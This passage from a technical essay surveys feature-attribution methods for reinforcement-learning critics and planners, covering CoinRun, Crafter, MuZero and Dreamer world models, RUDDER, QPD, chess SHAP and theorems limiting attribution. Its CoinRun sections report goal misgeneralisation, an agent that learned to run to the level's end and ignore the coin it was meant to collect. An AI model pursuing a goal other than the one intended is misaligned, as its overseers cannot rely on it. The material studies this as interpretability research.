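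Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he pointed out several problems with the attribution test that matter for anyone who wants to repeat it.

Hilton's network learned to play the original CoinRun, but the levels with the moved coin came from Procgen, a collection of randomly generated games whose version of CoinRun lacks the squares that show the character's speed. Some of the change in the attributions could therefore be due to the missing squares rather than the moved coin. Running the attribution tools on Procgen levels with the coin in its usual place would separate the two causes.

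The test also used the changed levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. NMF keeps the directions that explain most of the attribution, so if the coin's share became weaker without disappearing, NMF might have left out the coin's direction. Hilton suggested finding the directions in ordinary levels and keeping them fixed while computing attributions in the changed ones.

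Even a real fall in the coin's attribution could have two causes, because an activation's attribution is its size multiplied by the average gradient along the path. For example, a coin unit with an activation of 4 and an average gradient of 0.5 contributes 2 points to V. Its contribution falls to 0.5 if the activation drops to 1, which means that the early layers no longer respond strongly to the coin. It also falls to 0.5 if the gradient drops to 0.125, which means that the later layers make less use of the response. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. Anyone trying to repair the network would need to know the cause, since it determines which layers are at fault.

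Finally, Hilton notes that the researchers named each direction from the frames that activated it most, and that such extreme examples can be misleading. In his own study, every example for one direction contained a buzzsaw, but the direction often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them. Similarly, a direction that gives little weight to coins may still have coins in most of its top examples.

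### The critic's estimate with and without a coin

Looking at V itself avoids most of these problems. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average output on 950 images, some with a coin in view and some without, from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end. The average was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

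This comparison doesn't require a baseline, a hidden layer or a choice of directions. It also includes two combinations that ordinary levels lack, a coin without the end of the level and the end of the level without a coin. Averaging could still hide the coin's effect if it raises V in some images and lowers it in others, and a small effect might not reach significance. But if the critic had learned to predict reward from the coin itself, the difference should have been large.

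Koch and colleagues also made gradient maps of V to see what raised the value estimate at the end of the level. In both ordinary and changed levels, the wall there was at least as bright as the coin, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws were highlighted only occasionally. The maps of ordinary levels therefore gave some warning before anyone moved the coin.

The warning was weak, however. As in Hilton's study, the signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise V, so Koch and colleagues relied only on the attributions' size. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat. They had also divided each map by its own largest value, so coins that looked equally bright in two frames could have had different effects on V.

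The averages and maps come from agents that the team itself trained. They show that a critic trained on ordinary levels can learn to value the wall instead of the coin, but they don't show exactly what the coin detector contributed in Hilton's network.

### Through the wall

A further experiment by Langosco and colleagues showed that the agent's actor and critic had made different mistakes. They changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally have been. An agent that acted to keep this estimate high would have stopped there, or turned back after going through. The actual agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

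The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. In ordinary levels these can't lead to different outcomes, because the wall stops the character and the coin ends the level.

The actor's behaviour is clear, but how to interpret the critic's estimates is less certain. The area beyond the wall is unlike anything in training, so a low estimate there may be arbitrary rather than a sign that the critic assigns high value to the wall specifically. The critic guided the actor's learning in ordinary levels but played no part in the actor's choices in the changed ones.

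Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. A perfect attribution of that function would then assign the coin its correct share of the value, but the agent would still run past the coin.

### Five critics that agree in training

The attributions from ordinary levels correctly identified channels that responded to objects and affected the estimate, and the edits confirmed this for buzzsaws and enemies. They also explained sudden errors in V. A positive attribution to the coin probably described accurately how that network computed V in that frame, but it didn't show that a coin would raise V anywhere else.

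Extending the coin-and-wall example shows why. Let c be 1 if the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and define w the same way for the end wall. In ordinary levels, c and w are always equal. All five critics in the table raise V by 2 points when both come into view, so we cannot distinguish them using ordinary levels. The attributions are integrated gradients with a baseline of c = w = 0.

| Rise in V | Attribution to coin | Attribution to wall | Rise with the coin alone | Rise with the wall alone |
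|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + w | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2cw | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2(c + w − cw) | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3c − w | +3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2w | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |

The critics in the first three rows have identical attributions, but a coin in the middle of a level would raise V by 1 point under the first critic, by nothing under the second and by 2 points under the third. A viewer who saw +1 for the coin could not tell which change to expect. The key-and-door critic and the two-key critic looked alike for the same reason.

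Attribution helps here because it separates the last two critics from the others, which their estimates in ordinary levels can't do. A share of 0 for the coin and +2 for the wall would be good reason to worry about the critic's estimates when the coin is moved. In a real network, the coin detector may also stop responding when the coin is away from the wall. Then c would be wrong, and even a critic that computes c + w from its detectors would miss the coin.

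To find out what a coin is worth by itself, one has to show the critic a coin by itself.

### Diamonds and pickaxes

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tests another critic in this way. The researchers trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The network receives a list of symbols instead of an image, so the researchers could add or remove one item without changing anything else.

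The researchers made four versions of each of many states, with and without a diamond and with and without an iron pickaxe. The critic's estimate was highest with both present in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the order were random. The researchers left out states in which the agent had the materials to make the pickaxe, since a diamond without a pickaxe would have real value there. The corresponding result for iron and a stone pickaxe was 87.67 per cent. The critic's estimate was higher with a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than with an unripe one in 99.31 per cent of cases.

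Naderi and colleagues' criterion doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable. A critic that added 1 point for a diamond and 1 point for a pickaxe would also give its highest estimate when both were present, even though it would add just as much for a diamond without the pickaxe. The Shapley interaction would be a better test, because it is zero for that critic and positive for one that adds more for a diamond when the agent has the pickaxe.

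Their test with water is closer to this. They measured how much nearby water raised V and checked whether the increase was largest when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. It was in 82.25 per cent of cases, compared with 83.24 per cent for food. An additive critic would fail this test because it would give water the same value in every condition.

The Crafter critic probably did better than the CoinRun critics because the relevant features appeared separately in its training. An agent in Crafter can find a diamond before it has the right pickaxe, and the critic can learn the difference from the rewards that follow. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level.

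The sign of an attribution can mislead in Crafter too. In 89.1 per cent of the pairs tested, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered V in both early and late scenes. Tools help the agent, but a full inventory also indicates that it has already collected most of the available rewards. A negative attribution to a pickaxe could therefore be correct without meaning that the agent would do better without the pickaxe.

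The actor and critic also seem to have agreed more closely than in CoinRun. In 69.0 per cent of 10,000 episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Dying did not reduce its reward, but each unit of lost health reduced it by 0.1. Just before these deaths, V was negative in 71.84 per cent of cases, so the critic predicted a lower return from playing on than the zero that follows death. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

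## Can the value of a plan be divided among its parts?

The critics in CoinRun and Crafter rate the agent's current situation. Some agents also have a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward for each action, and use it to rate sequences of actions before taking them. MuZero searches through such sequences before every move. Dreamer agents use them to train an actor, which then chooses actions without planning. One can divide a plan's value among the features of the current state or among the steps of the plan, and the two divisions raise different problems.

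### The terms of a plan's value

Take a plan of H actions that starts in state s. The world model predicts the rewards r̂₀, r̂₁, … along the way and a final state ŝ_H, which the critic then rates. The plan's value is

U = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V(ŝ_H).

The critic's term represents the rewards that come after the plan ends, which *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) calls rewards beyond the planning horizon.

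U is a weighted sum, so linearity splits any Shapley value or integrated gradient exactly over its terms:

φ_i(U) = Σ_k γ^k φ_i(r̂_k) + γ^H φ_i(V(ŝ_H)),

provided that the actions, the baseline and the removal rule stay the same throughout. Suppose the delivery vehicle plans two steps with γ = 0.9, and the only difference from the baseline is a headwind. The model predicts that the wind will lower each step's reward by 0.5 and leave the vehicle with 5 litres less fuel, and the critic values fuel at 0.1 per litre. The wind's attribution is −0.5 for the first step, −0.45 for the second and 0.81 × (−0.5), or about −0.41, for the final state. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a tool that splits Q-values over time in this way to find out when the agent expects particular rewards. It can also split them by type of reward.

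The last term needs more care. The vehicle's critic has no input for wind, which affects V only through the predicted fuel. The chain rule gives

∂V(ŝ_H)/∂x_i = Σ_j ∂V/∂ŝ_j × ∂ŝ_j/∂x_i,

where the first factor describes how the critic rates the predicted state and the second describes how the prediction depends on the present. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a program can compute such gradients because the learned dynamics are themselves a differentiable network. But the product mixes the two factors. If the model predicted a loss of only 1 litre and the critic valued fuel at 0.5 per litre, the wind would get the same attribution. An engineer who thought it too large couldn't tell which network to correct. Attributing V to the features of the imagined state, and looking separately at how the wind changes that state, would separate the two.

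This is harder in a real agent. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the critic of DreamerV3 reads the world model's internal representation, whose units don't come with names like "fuel". DreamerV3 also trains its critic on a more complicated sum, which *R2-Dreamer* (2026) gives as

R_t = r_t + γc_t [(1 − λ)V(s_(t+1)) + λR_(t+1)].

Here λ sets the weight of later imagined steps, and c_t is a flag for whether the episode continues. The attributions still split over the terms, but each later term is a product. If lava ahead changes the predicted flag from 1 to 0, the lava gets a large negative share of every later term, even if it changes none of the predicted rewards or the critic's ratings.

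### What stays fixed when a step is removed?

Suppose an agent's plan is to take a key and then open a door, and the plan is worth 10. If the first step is deleted and the second is kept, the agent ends up at a locked door and the plan is worth 0. If the agent is forbidden to take the key but can replan, it finds another route worth 8. Taking the key therefore contributes 10 if the rest of the plan stays fixed and 2 if the agent replans.

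| Steps available | Value if the rest stays fixed | Value if the agent replans |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 8 |
| Take the key | 0 | 8 |
| Open the door | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| **Shapley value of each step** | 5 | 1 |

Shapley values still depend on whether the plan is fixed. They divide all 10 points if it is, but with replanning they divide only the 2 points by which the plan beats the alternative.

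Both numbers are correct. The 10 shows that the rest of the plan depends on the key, which someone checking the plan's logic needs to know. Someone deciding whether to lock the key away needs the 2. The 2 also depends on routes outside the plan. If a second route worth 10 opened up, the key's contribution would fall to 0, even though the plan had not changed.

Holding the plan fixed also requires a replacement for the deleted step. The replacement could be waiting, or an average over the actions the agent might have taken. COMA, an earlier method for training teams of agents, averages over one agent's possible actions while holding its teammates' actions fixed.

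A learned world model may give poor estimates for either kind of removal. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predicted rewards with the real ones in two simple control tasks and Breakout. The predictions were accurate over one or two steps but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's own behaviour. The paper then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in one task and four in the others, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. A trained agent would presumably seldom walk up to a locked door without the key, so a model trained on few examples of this might not predict 0.

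Replanning relies on the same model. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy assigns high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated the values of final states by continuing the imagined sequences at random, the search failed completely in Breakout and one of the control tasks. Forbidding the agent's preferred step could also push the search towards unfamiliar sequences. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), however, reports that planning corrects errors in the model. A value from a full search is therefore probably more reliable than one from a single imagined sequence, but neither measures what would really happen.

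Each contribution is a difference between two uncertain estimates, so small contributions are the least reliable. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports an experiment in which a critic rated the states that followed different candidate actions. The critic ordered 57 per cent of 195 pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 53 per cent for the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps and 71 per cent for the quarter with the largest. Although many individual differences were uninformative, choosing actions by these ratings still raised the agent's success rate from 56.9 to 70.4 per cent.

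### RUDDER's differences of predictions

A step's contribution can also be measured by how much it changes a prediction of the return, without deleting the step. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this to speed up learning when rewards arrive late. It trains an LSTM, a network with a memory, to predict an episode's total return at every step. The agent then learns from the change in prediction that each step produces, as if that change were a reward.

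Suppose the agent enters the room that contains the key, takes the key half the time and otherwise uses the route worth 8. A perfect network predicts 9 after the agent enters, 10 after it takes the key and still 10 after it opens the door. Entering gets 9 because no prediction came before it. Taking the key gets 1, and opening the door gets 0. The shares add up to 10 because the intermediate predictions cancel.

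The key's 1 point measures the step's contribution in a third way, as its advantage over what the agent usually does. If the agent always took the key, the prediction would be 10 from the start and the key would get nothing. The door gets nothing because it was already certain to open. Scoring steps this way suits an algorithm that has to decide which actions to encourage, but it would be a strange explanation of why the plan works.

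Arjona-Medina and colleagues also address a problem they call "explaining away". If the input shows an open door, a network can predict the return from that alone and ignore the key that opened it. They feed the network the changes between successive steps, so that an early event doesn't reappear in every later input. In the Atari version, the network also receives the current frame, so some of the problem may remain.

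They also considered dividing the prediction with integrated gradients, but preferred differences. Integrated gradients use the whole sequence, so an action's share can depend on what happened later, which makes the new rewards noisy. This could be an advantage when explaining a finished episode, since the key's importance may only become clear when the agent reaches the door.

RUDDER learned faster than its competitors on three artificial tasks. In one of them, the agent was rewarded for defusing a bomb only at the end of the episode, while small immediate rewards encouraged it to run away. On 52 Atari games, the researchers added RUDDER to PPO. It learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29, just over half. The gains were clearer in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In one of these, Bowling, the original reward comes at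 the end of the episode, but RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

These results are only indirect evidence that the attributions are right. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards within an episode leaves the best policy unchanged if the total stays the same, and they add a correction at the end to keep the total fixed. Bad attributions therefore slow learning without changing what the agent should learn. The fast learning suggests that many of the shares fell on useful actions, but it doesn't verify any particular share.

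### Integrating along the trajectory

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also use attribution for training. Their method, QPD, divides a team's value estimate among its members. A central critic estimates Q for the whole team from every member's observations and actions. QPD applies integrated gradients to this estimate and, for each member, adds up the shares assigned to its inputs. Each member's network then learns to predict that member's total.

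Instead of a single straight line, QPD's path follows the states and actions that actually came next, up to the end of the episode, with a straight segment between each pair of neighbours. The end serves as the baseline, since no return is left to collect there. If x_t is the team's input at step t and x_T the input at the end, then

Q(x_t) − Q(x_T) = [Q(x_t) − Q(x_(t+1))] + … + [Q(x_(T−1)) − Q(x_T)].

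Integrated gradients divide each bracket completely among the inputs, so the shares from all the brackets add up to Q(x_t) if the critic outputs 0 at the end, as it should.

Yang and colleagues argue that this path is more accurate because it follows how the features really change. They criticise RUDDER for using a straight line to a baseline of zeros, although RUDDER's reported experiments used differences of predictions instead. With a real path, however, two episodes can pass through the same state with the same value and produce different explanations of it, depending on what happens next. For example, the key-and-door critic, 10kd, gives a value of 10 when the agent is at the door holding the key. The key gets all 10 points if the agent uses it up and then walks away from the door, but the door gets them all if the agent walks away first and loses the key later. The straight line gives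 5 to each in both cases.

The team tested QPD on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 12 training runs per scenario. In a battle between two armies, each with eight units of two types, QPD's median win rate was 85 per cent, compared with 16 for QMIX, the best of the four competing methods. When the enemy had one more unit, QPD won 8 per cent and the others won none. QMIX was slightly better in three easier battles. Yang and colleagues also found that five points per segment worked about as well as 25, whereas one or two made training unstable. But they didn't compare the real path with a straight line, so the win rates don't show whether the path was responsible for QPD's better results.

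### Removing pieces from a chessboard

A chess engine also plans, since it evaluates a position by searching through future moves. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) divides this evaluation among the pieces. The features are all the pieces except the kings, and removing a feature means taking the piece off the board. The baseline is a board with only the two kings, which is always a draw.

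The engine, Stockfish, scores positions in hundredths of a pawn. Spinnato converts a score s into a probability that White wins,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368s)),

so the baseline is 0.5. A lead of one pawn becomes 0.59 and a lead of nine pawns becomes 0.96. Doubling the nine-pawn lead adds only about 0.03 more, so a piece's share depends heavily on whether the game is already decided.

Stockfish searches again whenever pieces are removed, so both players can replan. A piece's score reflects how well White could do with and without it, averaged over many boards that also lack other pieces. The score doesn't explain the chosen move, which Puri and colleagues' SARFA tries to do.

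Some of the results match what a chess teacher would say. In one position, a white rook with room to move contributes 0.56 to White's chances, while a black rook blocked in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate. But the mate appears only on some of the boards with pieces missing, and Spinnato notes that such a threat may not be usable in the actual game. The paper gives selected examples and does not test whether the scores help players.

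Some compromises in the calculation could also affect the scores. Stockfish gets five seconds for the original position but a tenth of a second for each altered one, so part of the total may come from the deeper search. If removing pieces makes a position illegal, the program gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it scores it as a draw. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes roughly five minutes to compute. Fourteen pieces have 16,384 subsets, but the program evaluates at most 10,000 altered boards. The kings never receive a score, even when the best move is a king move.

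### Critics that use a learned world model

Very little published work seems to attribute the value estimates of MuZero- or Dreamer-type agents. The closest examples concern AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which plans with the real rules of the game. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), which presents a software library, demonstrates gradient maps on the value output of a chess network trained like AlphaZero. Spinnato cites work by Czech and co-workers that applied integrated gradients to a similar network's predicted chance of winning. These attributions explain how the network rates a single position before any search, so the problem of separating a prediction from its rating doesn't arise.

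Researchers have studied other parts of agents with learned models. For example, *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* identifies small subnetworks that store and use memories. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found in *Visualizing MuZero Models* that MuZero's imagined states can drift from the internal states that the network computes from real observations. This would be a difficulty for attribution, because the critic may then be rating a final state that no real observation would produce, which is another case of an impossible input.

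Other explanations of planning agents use the world model without dividing the plan's value among its parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) traces chains of causes from an action through the environment to a reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to work backwards from a different action to the state of the world in which the agent would have preferred it. Users who saw these explanations understood the agent's policy significantly better. For the agent with the key, such an explanation might be that it would have taken the other route if the door had been further away.

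### Expected reward in reasoning models

A language model's step-by-step solution to a problem is another kind of sequence to explain. The model writes the solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a checker scores the result. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action and attributes the expected score to units inside the model. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), estimates how good an answer is from the scores of sampled answers, so it needs no critic network.

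Let h_t be the activations of one layer when the model writes token a_t, and let A_t be the advantage assigned to that token. The score of unit i is

Σ_t h_(t,i) × ∫₀¹ A_t × ∂ log π(a_t | αh_t)/∂h_(t,i) dα,

averaged over sampled answers, with a baseline of zero activation. A unit scores highly if it makes the tokens of successful answers more probable and those of unsuccessful ones less so. The final score needn't have a gradient, since it enters only through A_t.

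The method uses the integral from integrated gradients, but for a given answer, the scores of all the units add up to the change in each token's log-probability between zero and full activation, multiplied by A_t and summed over the tokens. This isn't the change in expected reward, because the model would write different answers with its activations at zero. The IPG scores are therefore better for ranking units than for dividing up the reward, and Li and colleagues mostly use them for ranking.

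They tested the ranking by switching off the top features of a small mathematics model. Its accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 63.0 to 28.8 per cent, but only to 59.8 per cent when they switched off random features. Switching off the top features lowered performance on general instructions by only about 1 point. When they amplified the top-ranked neurons instead, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 65.8 per cent. The model wrote a new answer each time, so it had the chance to find another way to the solution. These results are good evidence that the method finds units that matter for solving such problems.

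Li and colleagues also compared IPG's ranking with a more direct measure, which switches off groups of neurons and records the effect. Among the top 5 per cent of neurons, IPG agreed with this measure on about 30 per cent, integrated gradients on 9 per cent and random choice on 6 per cent. IPG therefore still missed most of the neurons that the direct measure ranks highest. This may be partly because IPG uses answers the model has already written, whereas switching off a neuron can change the model's line of reasoning.

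## Does a high attribution mean that the agent wants the feature?

Suppose that an agent "wants" a feature if it is willing to give up some other reward to get or keep it. Whether a positive attribution of V to a feature, such as +5 for a key, is evidence that the agent wants it depends on why the feature is associated with high value estimates.

### Three readings of a positive score

Imagine an agent in a room with a lamp, with one move left in the episode. Its critic has learned V = 10f, where f is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. When the lamp is on and the baseline is "off", any complete method gives the lamp +10. At least three different rooms could have produced this critic:

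- The lamp itself earns the reward. The agent receives 10 points if the lamp is on at the end.
- The lamp leads to the reward. There is always a parcel worth 10 points in the room, but the agent needs light to find it.
- The lamp is only evidence of the reward. A sensor turns it on when a parcel arrives, and the agent can find the parcel in the dark.

The rooms differ in what happens to the agent's return when someone interferes.

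| Role of the lamp | Return if someone turns the lamp off | Return if the lamp stays on but there is no parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Earns the reward itself | 0 | 10 |
| Leads to the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Is evidence of the reward | 10 | 0 |

The critic outputs 10 with the lamp on and 0 with it off in all three rooms, so V and any attribution of V are the same in each. But giving up a point to keep the lamp on would be worthwhile only in the first two rooms. The end wall in CoinRun was evidence, like the lamp in the third room, and the coin's attribution mostly disappeared when researchers moved the coin away from the wall.

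### A reward that changes V but not the best actions

The strongest formal reason for caution comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is 0 once the episode has ended. For every step from s to s′, add the reward

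F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that starts in s₀, the added rewards cancel one another except for a single term:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The return from s therefore falls by Φ(s) whatever the agent does, which gives

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The attributions do change. By linearity, with the same baseline and removal rule,

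φ_i(V′) = φ_i(V) − φ_i(Φ).

Suppose the agent with the key has one move left and can either try the door or wait. Trying the door earns 10 points if the agent is there with the key, so V = 10kd, and the key and the door each get an attribution of 5. A designer then adds shaping with Φ = 10k and γ = 1, so the agent receives 10 points when it picks up the key and loses 10 on its last move if it still has the key.

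| Quantity | Original rewards | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| V at the door with the key | 10 | 0 |
| V at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution to the key | +5 | −5 |
| Attribution to the door | +5 | +5 |
| Q(try the door) − Q(wait) | 10 | 10 |

The key's attribution changes sign, although trying the door is still better than waiting by the same 10 points. The shaped rewards even include a bonus for picking up the key. But V includes only future rewards, and by this time the agent has already received the bonus, while the deduction is still to come.

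Other potentials can turn the optimal value function V into any function U that is 0 at the end of the episode, because the potential Φ = V − U makes the shaped value function U. If Φ = V, for example, the shaped value and all its attributions are 0 in every state. Optimal behaviour alone therefore does not constrain the attributions of V.

Ng and colleagues also show that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the rewards may make a different policy optimal, except multiplying them all by a positive number. When the environment is known, even more changes leave the optimal policy the same. For example, lowering the reward for waiting at the door would never change the best action there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the 1999 result to all transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

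Watching the agent learn doesn't necessarily show whether it wants the feature either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with its Q-values raised by Φ. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable, but their value estimates always differ by Φ(s).

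The attributions can still describe the critic accurately. Someone who knows the reward function can tell whether it includes shaping and take Φ into account. But it is a mistake to use attributions of V to infer what an agent wants without also looking at its rewards.

### Comparing actions in the same state

A defender of attribution can answer this objection by attributing the difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels, and the attributions are the same with and without shaping. For example, when trying the door is compared with waiting, the key and the door each get +5 under both reward functions. Shaping doesn't change attributions of the advantage either.

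But this no longer explains why the state is good. A feature that raises every action value equally, like the full tank at the fork, gets an attribution of 0, even if the agent spent most of the episode securing it.

At an earlier choice, when the agent could take the key or walk past it, the attribution to k doesn't show whether the agent wants the key. Shaping doesn't affect the difference in value between the two actions, but the agent doesn't have the key yet, so k is 0, as at the baseline, and gets no attribution. The difference is attributed to other features, such as the key being within reach.

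Attributing the difference between two actions' Q-values doesn't settle which of the three readings is right either. Suppose the agent with the lamp can search the room or wait. Q(search) − Q(wait) is 10f if the lamp provides the light for the search, and also 10f if the lamp only indicates that a parcel has arrived. If the reward is for the lamp itself, the difference is 0 because the agent receives the reward whether it searches or not, so the lamp gets no attribution even though the reward is for the lamp.

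### What a complete and linear attribution can't reveal

Even when the rewards are known, it can be hard to infer from an attribution how the critic would respond to a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove this for any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

The theorem concerns a test in which a person sees the attributions and answers a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether its output would rise if a feature increased slightly. The test's sensitivity is how reliably the person answers yes when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is how reliably the person answers no when the correct answer is no. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent for each, and always answering yes gives 100 per cent sensitivity and 0 per cent specificity. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the attributions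 makes the two add up to more than 100 per cent in the worst case over possible models.

This requires two further assumptions. First, the class of models must be moderately rich, so that a function can change shape near the current input and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks easily can. Second, the baseline must not lie entirely within the small neighbourhood that the question is about, because the function has to compensate outside it.

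Suppose two critics have a single feature x, a robot's battery charge, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 4. The first computes V = 2x. The second rises by 4 points per unit until x = 3 and then falls by 4 points per unit. Both output 0 at the baseline and 8 now, so by completeness both attributions are +8. But a little more charge would raise the first estimate and lower the second, so we can't infer the effect of more charge from the attribution alone. The same is true with more features. If we add the same terms for speed and distance to both critics, integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values still attribute +8 to charge.

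Linear critics avoid this problem because their slope is the same everywhere. If a feature changes by 4 and its attribution is 8, the slope is 2 at every value of the feature. But the attribution adds little here, since people can read the slope of a linear critic directly from its weights. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes the same criticism of explanation methods in general.

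The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might usually be more reliable for trained critics. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained models and found that answers based on attributions often had close to chance accuracy.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) associates this theorem with highly non-linear models and contrasts it with its own impossibility result, which concerns very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. But the theorem does not seem to require a highly non-linear model, since the second battery critic has only one bend. The paper proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. If the key and the door form one group, the group gets 10 and the joint effect does not have to be split, but the attribution no longer gives any information about the key alone.

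Attributions are also limited as evidence of what agents trained in some environment value in general. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the critics 3c − w and 3w − c, where c is the coin and w the wall, give identical estimates, but one ranks the coin higher and the other the wall. A ranking that stays the same across equally good critics must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) bases a general theorem on this contradiction: with strongly correlated features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up to a total.) An attribution can still be faithful to one critic, but retraining the agent could reverse the order.

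### Positive scores for features the agent has enough of

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a simple case where the sign misleads. A model computes

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²,

where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so x has an attribution of +2. Someone who saw this, and knew that 1 was already above average, might expect a larger x to do even better. But 2 is the highest output the model can give. If x were a vehicle's speed, a positive attribution would be consistent with the vehicle already travelling at the ideal speed.

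In the road-sign example, the attributions changed size when the vehicle visited its two states in different proportions. A change in how often feature values occur can also change an attribution's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² with independent features and a current x₂ of 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, so the attribution of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. In both cases, raising x₂ from 4 lowers the output at an initial rate of 8 per unit.

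Kumar and colleagues trace another difficulty to the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. Suppose V = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each averages 0. The Shapley value always gives each feature half of V. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, V is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though adding 1 to x₁ raises V by only 0.1 and adding 1 to x₂ raises it by 10. They argue that the axiom suits models that are sums but is much harder to justify for other models. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms.

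Kumar and colleagues also point out that Shapley values usually explain why an output differs from the average, which may not be a comparison anyone cares about. If half of an agent's states are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the average is 5, but no state has that value. One response is to choose a better comparison. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes variants that take their baselines from counterfactual examples, which are similar inputs with a different outcome. Kumar and colleagues anticipate this response but accept only part of it, because even with a desirable comparison state, the score doesn't show what changing one feature would do.

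Finally, they object that readers can misuse attributions, citing research in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. In another case, managers declared a model useful because the features with high weights matched their business intuitions. Readers would probably accept a critic for the same reason if a coin had a positive attribution.

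### Irrelevant features with large scores

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees the output if keeping those features at their current values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed.

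In one of their examples, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it depends on the other two features:

| x₂, x₃ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if x₁ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Output if x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the state (1, 0, 0), x₁ guarantees an output of 1 whatever the values of x₂ and x₃. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are about −0.04 for x₁, −0.17 for x₂ and −0.29 for x₃, so the only relevant feature gets the score closest to zero. If the output for (0, 1, 1) were 2 instead of 3, x₁ would get exactly 0.

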